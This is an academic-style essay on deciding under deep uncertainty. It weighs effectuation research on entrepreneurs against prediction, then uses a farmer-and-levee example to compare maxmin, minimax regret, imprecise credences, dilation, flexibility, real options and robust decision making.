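We should be cautious about these figures because the entrepreneurs rated their own performance and described their own methods in the same survey. A confident person might give high ratings to everything, and a founder whose business did well may remember a series of early guesses as a plan.

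The negative result for affordable loss may be partly due to who answered the survey. Suppose a cautious founder has a 30% chance of gaining $20,000 and otherwise loses $5,000, while a bold founder has a 30% chance of gaining $50,000 and otherwise loses $40,000. Among surviving businesses, bold founders seem to do much better. But the cautious founder's expected result is 0.3 × 20,000 − 0.7 × 5,000 = $2,500, and the bold founder's is 0.3 × 50,000 − 0.7 × 40,000 = −$13,000. Affordable loss is meant to help people whose ventures fail, and a survey of people currently running a business mostly leaves them out.

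If effectual reasoning is a good response to uncertainty, its advantage should grow as uncertainty increases. Smolka and colleagues describe no model that tests this, but they cite a 2012 study in which Brettel, Mauer, Engelen and Küpper found that effectual reasoning was associated with better results in highly innovative corporate research projects, and predictive reasoning with better results in less innovative ones. This fits the theory, but innovative projects don't necessarily involve deep uncertainty, because a company can have good data on how they usually turn out.

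Planning also does well in the studies that Smolka and colleagues review. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa found that business planning generally helped small and new firms, though the size of the benefit depended on the firm's age and the local culture. Read and Dew themselves co-wrote a 2013 meta-analysis that linked planning to growth, size and sales in small and medium-sized firms. These results would be hard to reconcile with the claim that founders have no use for prediction, but they could be compatible with the weaker claim that planning helps less when founders know less.

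### Trials that taught founders to test their ideas

Surveys can't easily separate the effects of a method from the qualities of the people who choose it. Randomized trials address this problem because researchers assign people at random to learn the method. The best-known such trials in entrepreneurship taught founders to predict better.

Camuffo and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups. Both got ten training sessions on how to get market feedback and judge whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to work like scientists, by setting out a theory of why their idea should succeed, drawing hypotheses from it and testing them rigorously. The other group followed their own intuitions in applying the training. Over about a year, founders taught the scientific approach performed better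 than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to drop out.

In 2024 Camuffo and colleagues published a larger set of four trials with 759 firms. In these trials, the training did make founders more likely to abandon their idea. It also seemed to make them change course a few times, rather than never or many times. Quitting can be a good result, because a founder who gives up a bad idea early saves money and time.

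These trials did not compare predictive reasoning with effectual reasoning. Nobody taught the control group to work from their means, limit their losses or collect commitments, though some of them may have done so anyway. The training and effectual reasoning also both involve small steps and a willingness to change the goal, but the steps serve different purposes. A scientific founder talks to an office manager to find out whether offices want lunches, while an effectual founder talks to the same manager to get an order.

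The trials still count against the strongest claims for control. Sarasvathy thinks forecasts are of little use to new start-ups, but founders who learned to make and test predictions did better. The results show that founders can learn useful things about an uncertain market with reasonable effort. However, the trials had no third group that received equally good training in effectuation, so they don't show whether the same founders would have gained less from it.

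### The argument over testing the theory

Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015), in *Effectuation as Ineffectual?*, argued that effectuation was not yet a good scientific theory. They assessed whether its supporters had observed the phenomenon carefully, explained it with a clear model, and established the theory's value through tests and practical use. They concluded that it met several of the basic criteria but far from all, and that researchers had not tested it enough.

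In *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)*, Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues answered that the critics had attacked a straw man. One of their two main points is philosophical. They argue that the critics assume a stable world that theories describe correctly or incorrectly, whereas effectuation treats the world as something people are still making. They suggest asking whether effectuation is useful instead of whether it is true. Gupta, Chiles and McMullen (2016) similarly complain in *A Process Perspective* that the critics overlooked the theory's roots in the study of processes.

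This reply may be fair to effectuation as an account of how people act, but to judge whether effectual reasoning is useful, researchers still need to test whether it leaves people better off than the alternatives. The effect may be harder to measure if the world changes in response to what founders do, but researchers can compare founders who learned effectuation with founders who didn't.

Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues also argue that the critics missed most of the literature. They list 85 relevant works that the critics left out, including 28 empirical studies. The field does have data, then, but half of the 28 studies have samples of fewer than ten, many of them case studies of firms, and the list describes only one as a randomized experiment, with 93 business students. Case studies can show in detail how founders work with partners, but not how often the same approach fails.

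Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues also think that researchers, themselves included, have been confusing control as a strategy with control as an outcome. A founder uses control as a strategy when she works with things she already controls, such as her own time and skills. She achieves control as an outcome when she can affect what happens in her market. The chef may spend a year cooking only what she can afford for people she knows and still have no more influence over the demand for lunches than when she started. Surveys that ask founders about their strategies measure control as a strategy, but the case for control over prediction needs evidence about control as an outcome.

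### What the simulations assume

Computer simulations avoid some of the problems of surveys. A researcher can create thousands of artificial firms, give some of them an effectual rule and others a predictive one, and count the failures as well as the successes. But the results depend on how the researcher represents the two approaches and the market.

Welter and Kim (2017), in *Effectuation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, found that effectual firms outperformed predictive ones unless the predictive firms forecast the future correctly more than 75% of the time. This held in both "risky" and "uncertain" conditions, so they suggest extending effectuation to any situation in which the future is hard to predict. If they are right, the case for effectual reasoning depends on forecasts being poor, not on deep uncertainty, which is much less common.

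The simulation used an *NK model*, which biologists developed to study evolution. In this model a firm is a list of N yes-or-no choices, and the payoff from each choice depends on K of the others. The payoffs of all combinations make up a "landscape", with higher points for better results. When K is zero, each choice has its own best answer, and a firm can reach the top by improving one choice at a time. When K is large, the landscape has many peaks.

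For example, suppose the chef has to decide whether to serve hot or cold food and whether to deliver it. Cold food that customers collect earns 50. Hot food that they collect earns 40, because it cools on the way back to the office, and cold food that she delivers earns 45, because delivery costs money. Hot food that she delivers quickly earns 80. If she starts with cold food that customers collect and changes one thing at a time, either change lowers her earnings, so she stays at 50. To earn 80, she would have to change both things at once.

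*Balancing the perceptions of NK modelling with critical insights* (Arend, 2022) gives the clearest account of how Welter and Kim used this model, though it criticizes both NK models in general and theirs in particular. According to Arend, they had firms search the landscape using either effectual or predictive rules. A landscape that stayed the same stood for risk, and one that suddenly changed to a new random form stood for uncertainty.

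Arend objects that the simulation models neither approach in full. The effectual firms, for instance, have no limit on affordable loss, and the predictive firms do no real planning. In his view, the simulation clearly shows only that in a changing landscape, firms that hold to a rule for a short time do better than firms that hold to it for longer, unless the slower firms can predict very accurately where the peaks will be. This is much less surprising than a general advantage for effectuation would be, because a firm that reconsiders often will usually do better when the best position keeps moving and the firm can follow it without penalty.

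Arend also points out that the model leaves out some drawbacks of flexibility and some benefits of planning. A real firm that keeps changing direction has to retrain its staff, and may be short of capacity when demand arrives. A firm that plans can often carry out its next steps more accurately and efficiently. These omissions make flexible firms look better than they would be in practice, and we can't tell how far the 75% figure would move if the model included them.

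He also objects to how the model represents risk and uncertainty. A market that stands still is not the same as one with known probabilities, and he doubts that a random draw from a uniform distribution has anything to do with uncertainty. The second objection seems weaker, because a simulated firm can be ignorant of the distribution even if the programmer knows it. But the firms choose from a fixed list, so every possible outcome is already a point on the landscape. The model therefore leaves out unknown outcomes, the kind of uncertainty for which Sarasvathy's case against prediction is strongest.

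The 75% threshold also depends on the payoffs. The farmer's choice between a forecast and a levee shows how much such a threshold can move. Let q be the chance that the forecast is right, which was 90% before. With the same crops, a farmer who follows it earns an average of 100q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 60q in a dry year and 40q in a flood year. With the same 0.3 chance of a flood and fee of 4, the forecast is worth

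0.7 × (40 + 60q) + 0.3 × 40q − 4 = 24 + 54q.

If the levee costs 28, it guarantees 72, and the forecast is better only if q is above 48/54, or about 89%. If the levee costs 25, the forecast has to be right more than 94% of the time. If the levee costs 20, it guarantees 80, and even a perfect forecast is worth only 78. Only the levee's cost differs between these cases; the farmer's uncertainty is the same. So an agent deciding when to stop forecasting has to compare the costs and payoffs in its own situation rather than use 75% as a general rule.

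This simulation has a more basic weakness as evidence for control. Arend notes that in the standard NK model the landscape is given from outside, and firms search it without shaping it. They change themselves to suit the market, which is flexibility, not control. The chef who switches from cold food to hot is adapting to what offices want. If she persuaded the offices to set aside a room for a shared hot lunch, she would be changing the landscape, which a standard NK model cannot represent. A win for effectual firms in such a model is evidence for keeping one's options open, but little evidence for the value of influencing the future.

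Mauer, Wuebker and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction and control*, built a model that comes closer to what effectuation is supposed to involve. Its agents are makers, who create products, and consumers, who may want them. Predictive makers gather information from consumers and adjust their product to suit them. Effectual makers instead enlist other makers to commit resources and develop the product with them. The simulation varies how unpredictable the environment is, how unclear the goals are, and how hard it is to tell which information matters. These correspond to Sarasvathy's three conditions, so the model can test whether effectual reasoning does better where she recommends it.

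Mauer and colleagues report that the success of each approach depends on the environment in a more complicated way than earlier work had suggested. This conflicts with the rule that more uncertainty always favors effectuation, and they conclude that the method has to suit both the idea and the context.

How far such a model tests control depends on what earns a high payoff. In an earlier simulation of effectual and predictive product design, summarized in the *Effectuation Publications Library*, makers did well when their product fitted the market's preferences. If consumers' preferences stay fixed, new partners can help a maker build something people already want, but they can't change what people want. Predictive makers then have an advantage from the start, because they are learning about what determines success. Effectual makers have the initial advantage if the researcher instead lets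 each new partner change what the market wants. Either result could be correct for some real markets, but we would need to know how much influence founders have to tell which applies.

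## When unknown probabilities make control more valuable

So far, the farmer has chosen between a forecast and a levee knowing that the chance of a flood is 0.3. Flood engineers often have no such figure. The philosopher Seamus Bradley points out that they must design defenses before anyone knows how future floods will be distributed. Suppose the farmer doesn't know the chance of a flood either, and can't rule out any probability from 0 to 1. The crops, the prices and the forecast's 90% accuracy stay the same, and we still assume that the levee always holds, though real levees may not.

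### The flood example without a known probability

If p is the probability of a flood, the tender crop has an expected value of 100 − 100p and the forecast 90 − 58p. The levee is worth 68 and the hardy crop 40, whatever p is. Under the maxmin rule, the farmer compares the lowest possible expected value of each option, which is 0 for the tender crop, 32 for the forecast, 40 for the hardy crop and 68 for the levee. The farmer therefore builds the levee, although the forecast had a higher expected value when p was 0.3.

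The farmer would also pay far more for the levee than before. With p at 0.3, the best alternative was the forecast at 72.6, so a levee that secures a crop worth 100 was worth at most 27.4. Under maxmin, the best alternative is the hardy crop at 40, so the levee is worth up to 60. The forecast loses all its value, because even if it were free, a farmer who followed it would average only 36 in a flood year, less than the 40 the hardy crop guarantees.

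Following the forecast pays far more in a dry year than in a flood year, so its value depends on the unknown probability p. The levee makes dry and flood years equally good, so a farmer who has built it no longer needs to know p.

Uncertainty about p leads a maxmin farmer to choose the levee only if the farmer's range includes high enough flood probabilities. No option here gains value as floods become more likely, so the worst case is always at the top of the range. If the farmer is sure that p lies between 0.1 and 0.35, the forecast is worth at least 90 − 58 × 0.35 = 69.7, and the farmer buys it. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5, the forecast might be worth only 61, and the farmer chooses the levee.

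### Other rules for the same ignorance

Maxmin is one of several rules for choosing without a probability. The table gives what a farmer needs for the main alternatives, again with p allowed to take any value from 0 to 1.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Largest regret | Best option if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender crop | 0 | 100 | 68 | below 0.238 |
| Forecast | 32 | 90 | 36 | between 0.238 and 0.379 |
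| Levee | 68 | 68 | 32 | above 0.379 |
| Hardy crop | 40 | 40 | 60 | never |

*Regret* is the gap between what an option earns and what the best option would have earned in the same kind of year. In a dry year the tender crop earns 100, so a farmer who built the levee has a regret of 100 − 68 = 32. In a flood year the levee is best, and a farmer who relied on the forecast has a regret of 68 − 32 = 36. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again the levee. The working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) distinguishes this rule, which Savage suggested, from Abraham Wald's rule of minimizing the largest loss, which is equivalent to maxmin.

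A farmer who minimizes the largest possible regret would pay at most 34 for the levee, compared with 60 under maxmin. If the levee costs c, the largest regret from choosing it is c, and the largest regret from choosing the forecast is 68 − c as long as the levee is fairly cheap. The two are equal when c is 34. If no levee were available, this farmer would buy the forecast, whose largest regret would be only 10, while a maxmin farmer would ignore it and plant the hardy crop. Not knowing p therefore makes this forecast worthless under maxmin but not under every cautious rule.

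An optimist who looks only at the best case plants the tender crop. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, as a compromise, ranking options by a weighted average of their best and worst cases. A farmer who gives the best case a weight of 0.7 values the tender crop at 70, the forecast at 72.6 and the levee at 68, and so buys the forecast. These are the same values the farmer would calculate if p were 0.3. The levee ranks first only if the weight on the best case is below about 0.62.

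Other rules permit an agent to choose control but don't require it. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed an agent to choose any option that is best under at least one probability in its set. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) favor a similar but slightly more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Under either rule, the farmer may choose the tender crop, the forecast or the levee, but not the hardy crop, because the levee is always better.

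### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who thinks that agents should always settle on a single probability, can explain the levee without a special rule for deep uncertainty. Any single probability above about 0.379 favors it. If the farmer treats the flood like Knight's urn and bets as if the chances were even, the forecast is worth 61, the tender crop 50 and the levee 68. The maxmin farmer who allows every probability acts exactly like someone who is certain of a flood, and such a person has little use for a flood forecast. On this view, a high probability of a flood, or a decision to act as if it were high, favors the levee, whether or not the farmer can put a number on that probability.

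This reply works for the original example, but ignorance itself can matter if we change the example slightly. Suppose the farmer can't buy a forecast but can also plant rice, which is worth 100 in a flood year and nothing in a dry one. Whatever p is, either rice or the tender crop has an expected value of at least 50, so no expected-utility maximizer would pay 55 for a levee, which would leave only 45. A maxmin farmer might pay it, because rice and the tender crop could each turn out to be worth nothing, and the hardy crop is worth only 40.

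However, the farmer could sow half the field with each crop and earn 50 in any weather. A maxmin farmer would then refuse the levee at 55 too. This is an instance of the minimax theorem from game theory. If an agent can freely mix its options and its set of probabilities has no gaps, the theorem implies that the maxmin choice is also the best choice under some single probability in the set. Tossing a coin to choose the crop would also give an average of 50, but only if the farmer abides by the result. Once the coin lands on rice, a maxmin farmer again faces a crop that might be worth nothing and will want to build the levee after all. Not knowing the probabilities can therefore make control more valuable, but mainly for agents that can't hedge or can't commit to a plan.

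Rice also undermines the idea that ignorance always counts against prediction. Put the forecast back on sale for 4 and the levee for 32. The forecast is right nine times in ten in both kinds of year, so a farmer who follows it earns 0.9 × 100 − 4 = 86 on average in a dry year and the same in a flood year. This beats the levee's 68 for every value of p. Now it is the forecast whose value doesn't depend on the unknown probability, and a farmer who ranks whole plans by maxmin would choose prediction. (The farmer does have to know how accurate the forecast is, which may be difficult without flood records.)

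So the first mechanism favors control over prediction when the agent can prevent the bad outcome but can't adapt well to it even with a warning. The farmer without rice is in that position, because the best crop for a flooded field is worth only 40. A city in an earthquake zone may be too, since a warning lets people leave but doesn't save the buildings.

Control can also reduce how much an agent needs to know, even if the Bayesian is right. To choose between the levee and the original forecast, the farmer only has to judge whether p is above 0.379. If a flood seems more likely than not, the farmer can build the levee without studying the river further. This resembles the easier predictions that effectual entrepreneurs make when a partner's promise has a large upside. But the advantage comes from having a clear-cut choice, so a farmer who was sure that floods were very rare could also skip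 the forecast and plant the tender crop.

### When free information is unwelcome

The second mechanism concerns information. For an expected-utility maximizer, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. "Free" means that learning uses no resources and leaves the options and their payoffs unchanged. Being told the ending of a detective novel doesn't qualify, because it may make the book less enjoyable to read. The statistician I. J. Good proved the result in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners of the proof to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

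The proof is short. Let f(j, k) be the probability of observing result k, multiplied by the expected utility of option j given that result. An agent that learns nothing has to choose one option for all the results together. An agent that learns first can choose the best option for each result. Good's theorem follows because

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Bradley and Steele illustrate the value of information with two urns. Urn X holds only black balls and urn Y only white ones. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a ball from it, and you can take a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white. If you must decide without knowing the result of the toss, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If you learn the result first, you can bet when the urn is X and decline when it is Y, which is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the information is worth 0.5.

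Now suppose you know only that each urn holds ten balls, and that there are ten black and ten white in total. Before you learn the result of the toss, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, because any surplus of black balls in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. But once you learn which urn the coin picked, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, whether it picked X or Y. This is *dilation*, in which learning something widens an agent's credence.

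Dilation can lead a maxmin agent to prefer ignorance. After learning which urn it is, the agent declines the bet and gets 0, because the bet's worst expected result is a loss of 1. Without that information, the bet is worth 1. An agent that foresees this would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning how the coin landed.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already noted in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) that dilation conflicts with Good's result. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld showed this conflict in decision problems much like the one with the urns, where agents with imprecise credences effectively pay to avoid free evidence. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to what the agent is trying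 to predict.

It may seem absurd that the toss matters when you know nothing about how the balls are divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar worry by considering each member of the "committee" of probability functions. A member who thinks X is mostly black treats the news that the coin picked X as good evidence for black, while one who thinks X is mostly white treats it as evidence against black. Each updates correctly, but they now disagree. It is less clear how an agent should respond to their disagreement.

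Bradley and Steele respond by giving up maxmin and keeping imprecise credences. Under their permissive rule, the agent might or might not take the bet after learning which urn it is, so it can't tell in advance what learning will be worth. Someone certain that all the black balls are in X would value learning at 1.5 if the agent then bet only on X, but at −0.5 if it bet only on Y. Not learning is worth 1, minus any fee. Neither choice is clearly better, so the agent may pay to remain ignorant but doesn't have to. They prove that this holds generally, and that accepting free evidence is always permissible under their rule. This result is weaker than Good's theorem, but they think no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better.

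In *Two out of three ain't bad*, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi defends the agent that refuses to learn. He argues that information still has positive value to the agent, which gives it up because commitment has value too. In the urn example, if you could commit in advance to taking the bet however the coin landed, learning the result would do no harm and you wouldn't pay to avoid it. You pay because, without that commitment, you would refuse the bet after learning the result.

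Commitment also matters to the farmer, whose problem is what philosophers call *belief inertia* rather than dilation. A range from 0 to 1 can't get any wider, but it may not get narrower either. Someone certain of a flood or of a dry year stays certain even after a forecast of the opposite. If the farmer takes both extremes seriously, along with everything between them, the range after any such forecast is still 0 to 1. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that this is a widespread problem for imprecise credences.

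Belief inertia would make the forecast useless to the farmer who can plant rice. The forecast was worth 86 to a farmer who can commit to following it. But a maxmin farmer who can't commit still thinks, after hearing "flood", that rice might be worth nothing. That farmer plants the hardy crop and ends up with 40 − 4 = 36, which is worse than not buying the forecast.

This requires extreme ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the statistician Peter Walley's view that beliefs close to this state can still lead to reasonable conclusions. If the farmer's range is 0.01 to 0.99, one forecast of "dry" lowers the top of the range to about 0.92, and a second, independent one lowers it to 0.55. The tender crop is then worth at least 45, which beats the hardy crop. An agent that can rule out certainty can usually learn, given enough evidence.

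Dilation and belief inertia make prediction less useful, but they don't make control itself more valuable. The bettor who pays not to learn how the coin landed takes the bet without gaining any influence over the urns. Dilation also requires evidence whose meaning is unclear, whereas a forecast of "flood" is clearly evidence for a flood. Market news may be closer to the urn example. A chef who hears that a large company is moving in next door may not know whether it will bring hundreds of customers or open its own canteen. This is similar to Sarasvathy's isotropy, where people can't tell which facts bear on their problem. Still, the chef can probably find out about the canteen by asking, which would be more useful than avoiding the news.

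### Whether rationality requires maxmin

Much of the argument that unknown probabilities favor control depends on maxmin, so it matters whether a rational agent has to follow that rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent follows it exactly when its preferences satisfy certain axioms. The agent must rank all options consistently. Its ranking must be continuous, so that no outcome is so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. If one option does at least as well as another in every state, the agent must not prefer the other. The remaining axioms are the weakened independence condition and uncertainty aversion, which together let the agent value hedging.

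These axioms don't specify how cautious an agent should be. The theorem shows that the agent acts as if it had some set of probabilities, but the set may contain only one. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer satisfies every axiom, since it regards a mixture of two equally good options as no worse than either. So a farmer who settles on a probability of 0.3 and buys the forecast violates none of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

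Critics doubt that agents should follow maxmin, even when they lack a single probability. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that maxmin preferences look reasonable in one-off choices but lead to absurd behavior over time. One of their examples, about sunk costs, uses Ellsberg's urn, in which only the number of red balls is known. You can first pay a fee for a prize if the ball drawn is yellow. You then learn whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, you bet on red or blue.

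If you didn't pay the fee, the maxmin plan is to bet on red, which has a known 1/3 chance of winning. If you paid, the better plan is to bet on blue, because you then win on either blue or yellow, which together have a known 2/3 chance. Suppose the ball isn't yellow. The fee can't be recovered and everyone faces the same two remaining bets, yet people who stick to their plans will bet on blue if they paid and red if they didn't.

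Siniscalchi replies that this follows from a choice about which of two principles to give up. *Dynamic consistency* requires agents to carry out the plan that seemed best at the start, and *consequentialism* requires them to consider only what can still happen. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences can't always satisfy both. It may be swayed by sunk costs if it keeps to its plans, or refuse information to stop itself from changing its mind if it looks only ahead. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider both behaviors absurd, but no agent has to show both. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings about giving up consequentialism, but sees nothing embarrassing about refusing information.

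Another objection is that cautious agents turn down sure gains. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone who offers you two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but a maxmin agent that considers each bet alone refuses both, because each might have an expected loss of 10. An agent that knows the second bet is coming can see that it will want the second if it takes the first, so it takes both. The objection is therefore serious mainly for agents that don't know which choices they will face later, which is often the case under deep uncertainty.

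Al-Najjar and Weinstein also consider the explanation that people in Ellsberg's experiments suspect the odds are rigged. They regard this caution as rational when an opponent could have fixed the odds, but as a mistake when nobody can manipulate the urn. A river doesn't flood more often because the farmer planted a tender crop, so the farmer has no such reason to assume the worst. A firm has reason to if rivals can exploit its weak points, and so does a bank deciding how to protect its customers from thieves. But their caution comes from what they believe about their opponents, and they would have reason for it even if they could put a number on every risk.

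Defenders of maxmin don't generally claim that everyone must share this caution. Siniscalchi treats attitudes to unknown probabilities as a matter of taste, like attitudes to risk. On this view, a maxmin agent's caution isn't irrational, but neither is buying the forecast for an agent who doesn't share that caution.

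## Flexible and robust plans as alternatives to control

An agent that gives up on forecasting can adopt a flexible or robust plan instead of shaping its environment. A farmer, for example, can stay flexible by leaving half the field unsown, or sow a robust crop that survives standing water, without forecasting floods or trying to prevent them. Anyone who defends control therefore has to show that it is better than such plans, as well as better than prediction.

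### The value of a longer menu

The standard account of flexibility comes from the economist David Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), which studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Kreps assumed that a set is always at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and allowed two sets combined to be strictly better than either one alone.

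Suppose you book a dinner several months ahead, and the caterer offers fish, steak, or a choice between them on the night. In one mood you would rate the fish 10 and the steak 4, and in another the fish 3 and the steak 8. If you add up your ratings of the best available dish in each mood, fish alone scores 13, steak alone scores 12, and the choice scores 10 + 8 = 18. If you knew what mood you would be in, the choice would be worth no more than the dish you prefer in that mood. So people who pay extra for the choice show that they don't know what they will want.

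Kreps proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few weak conditions acts as if they had a list of possible future preferences and valued a menu x at

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s),

where the maximum is over the dishes b on the menu and the sum is over the preferences s on the list. Savage's theory starts by giving the agent a list of everything that might happen. Kreps starts only with choices between menus and derives the list from them. This makes his approach useful for unclear goals and unknown outcomes, where most formal rules for choice don't apply.

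### Contingencies the agent can't foresee

Kreps later reinterpreted his result as a model of unforeseen contingencies, but very different lists can fit the same choices. For example, both lists below explain why a guest would always prefer the menu with more dishes.

| Dish | List A: moods 1, 2, 3 | List B: moods 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Steak | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Curry | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

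Menus of one, two and three dishes score 4, 5 and 6 under List A, and 3, 5 and 6 under List B. Both lists rank longer menus higher, so we can't tell from the guest's choices which list is right.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and curry, and the caterer adds a coin toss between fish and steak. Under List A, the menu scores 5 before and after, because the new coin toss is never better than the existing options. Under List B, the score rises from 4.5 to 5, because the new coin toss is the best option in the second mood. A guest who would pay to have it added therefore can't have List A in mind. Dekel and colleagues prove that the list is essentially unique if the agent will follow expected utility theory when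 it chooses from the menu. The size of the list then measures how uncertain the agent is about what may come up.

An agent like this only needs to allow that it may one day prefer grazing sheep to growing crops. It doesn't need to imagine the cause, such as a new dam upstream that turns its soil salty. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether such an agent really faces unforeseen contingencies, since it seems to foresee every way its preferences could change.

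The theorem also doesn't specify how long an agent's list should be. A farmer who never considers grazing will sell the right to graze too cheaply. Ahn and Sarver (2013) work out when people's choices of menus, together with what they later pick from them, show that someone completely overlooked a possibility, but this evidence arrives only after the menu is fixed.

### Waiting to build

In finance, an option is the right to do something without the obligation to do it. Deep South Challenge's *Decision-making in our uncertain world* (2023), a guide to planning for climate change, defines the term similarly. *Real options* theory applies this idea to physical investments such as levees.

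Suppose the river now floods the field every year. The hardy crop still earns 40 a year, and the tender crop earns 100 if something keeps the water out. The farmer plans to work the land for ten more years. A levee costs 200, would last all ten years, and has no resale value. Within a year, a town upstream will decide whether to build a dam that would end the floods for good.

| Plan | Ten-year total if the town builds the dam | Ten-year total if it doesn't | Average at even chances |
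|---|---|---|---|
| Build the levee now | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Wait a year, then build only if there is no dam | 940 | 740 | 840 |
| Never build | 940 | 400 | 670 |

Waiting costs the farmer 60 in the first year, because the field grows the hardy crop instead of the tender one. But half the time it saves the 200 for the levee, an average saving of 100, so waiting is better than building now by 40 on average. A farmer who compared only "build now" with "never build" would see a gain of 130 from building and miss the option of waiting.

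Waiting is better because the farmer can't undo the levee. If the farmer could recover some amount r by selling the levee when the dam arrived, building now would average 800 + 0.5r, which is better than waiting if r is above 80. Much control is similarly hard to reverse. A factory, a merger or a law may change the future in the agent's favor but later turn out to be a mistake. Effectual entrepreneurs avoid part of this problem by limiting what they can lose, and an airline that can return its planes has a fairly reversible kind of control.

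But waiting helps only if it is still possible to act later. If the only contractor in the district leaves this year, the farmer has to compare 800 with 670 and should build. An entrepreneur trying to shape a new market may also be unable to wait, since a rival could sign up the same partners first.

Even under deep uncertainty, whether the farmer should build the levee now or wait depends on which cautious decision rule the farmer uses. Building now is worth 800 and waiting is worth 740 + 200d, where d is the probability of the dam, so waiting is better when d is above 0.3. If the farmer can't rule out any value of d, the farmer should build now under maxmin, because waiting might be worth only 740. Under minimax regret, the farmer should wait, because the largest regret from waiting is 60 and the largest regret from building now is 940 − 800 = 140.

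The difference between flexibility and control also matters for the instrumental convergence thesis. Some of the theorems cited to support it show only that agents tend to keep their options open, and an agent with that tendency may have a reason to leave its environment alone.

### When an extra option does harm

Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse. This is true for an agent whose later choices will match its present plan, but agents with imprecise credences can't always rely on their later choices to match. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) uses a version of Ellsberg's urn with 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green. Someone draws a ball. If it is green, a maxmin agent wins a prize worth 1. If it isn't, the agent learns this and then bets on amber or blue for the same prize. Before the draw, the agent can instead take a safe deal that pays 1 if the ball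 is green and 0.5 otherwise.

As in the earlier sunk-cost example, the agent's preference reverses. At the start, it prefers the plan of betting on blue, which wins on two-thirds of the balls, over the plan of betting on amber, which might win on only one-third. Once it learns that the ball isn't green, it prefers to bet on amber.

| Kind of agent | What it does | Lowest expected value at the start |
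|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its plan | Bets on blue | 2/3 |
| Foresees that it would switch to amber | Takes the safe deal | 1/2 |
| Doesn't foresee the switch | Plans on blue, then bets on amber | 1/3 |

Siniscalchi studies the agent that foresees its own departures from its plan. Economists call this agent a *consistent planner* because it chooses the best plan among those it will carry out. It would pay up to 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 to have the bet on amber removed. Having that bet available does not harm an agent that can keep to its plan, and it does not always harm the consistent planner either. For example, if green paid nothing under either choice, the consistent planner would prefer amber both before and after the news.

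Siniscalchi gives another example of how valuable the ability to bind oneself can be. With illustrative numbers, suppose a correct bet on A or B pays 100, and the agent thinks the probability of A could be between 5% and 95%. Before betting, the agent can hear a report that is right 90% of the time. It wrongly indicates A in 5% of cases and B in another 5%. If A is true in only 5% of cases, the report wrongly indicates B in all of them, so a report of "A" is always false. If A is true in 95% of cases, a report of "A" is still false about one time in nineteen. After hearing "A", a maxmin agent therefore bets on B, because B has at least a 5% chance and A might have none.

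It does the same in reverse after hearing "B", so it always bets against a report that it knows is usually right, and wins only 10% of the time. If it could bind itself to follow the report, it would win 90% of the time. Without the report, its worst case is a 5% chance of winning. The report therefore improves on that worst case by 85 percentage points for an agent that can bind itself and by 5 for one that can't. Siniscalchi suggests that an agent could bind itself by signing a contract or by handing the decision to someone else or to a machine.

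Some readers will take this as a reason to reject maxmin, or at least this way of updating it. But an agent that does reason like this should want to control its own later choices, which requires no influence over its environment. It needs that control only if the news will leave it in doubt. The farmer waiting to hear about the dam doesn't need it, because after a year the farmer will know whether the floods are over.

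### How planners combine the approaches

River and coastal planners often have no agreed probabilities and have developed methods for making decisions without them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems like climate change. His alternative is *robust decision making*, which Mearns, Forest and colleagues (2025) present in full in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research*.

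In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and use computer models to test it in many possible futures, whereas the usual approach is to agree on how likely each future is and then rank the plans. They then search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which the plan meets its goals from those in which it fails. Decision makers weigh the trade-offs, change the plan and test it again. An analyst who tested the farmer's options this way would find that waiting does worse than building when the dam's probability is below 0.3. The farmer could then ask whether the dam is that unlikely, which is easier than estimating its probability from scratch.

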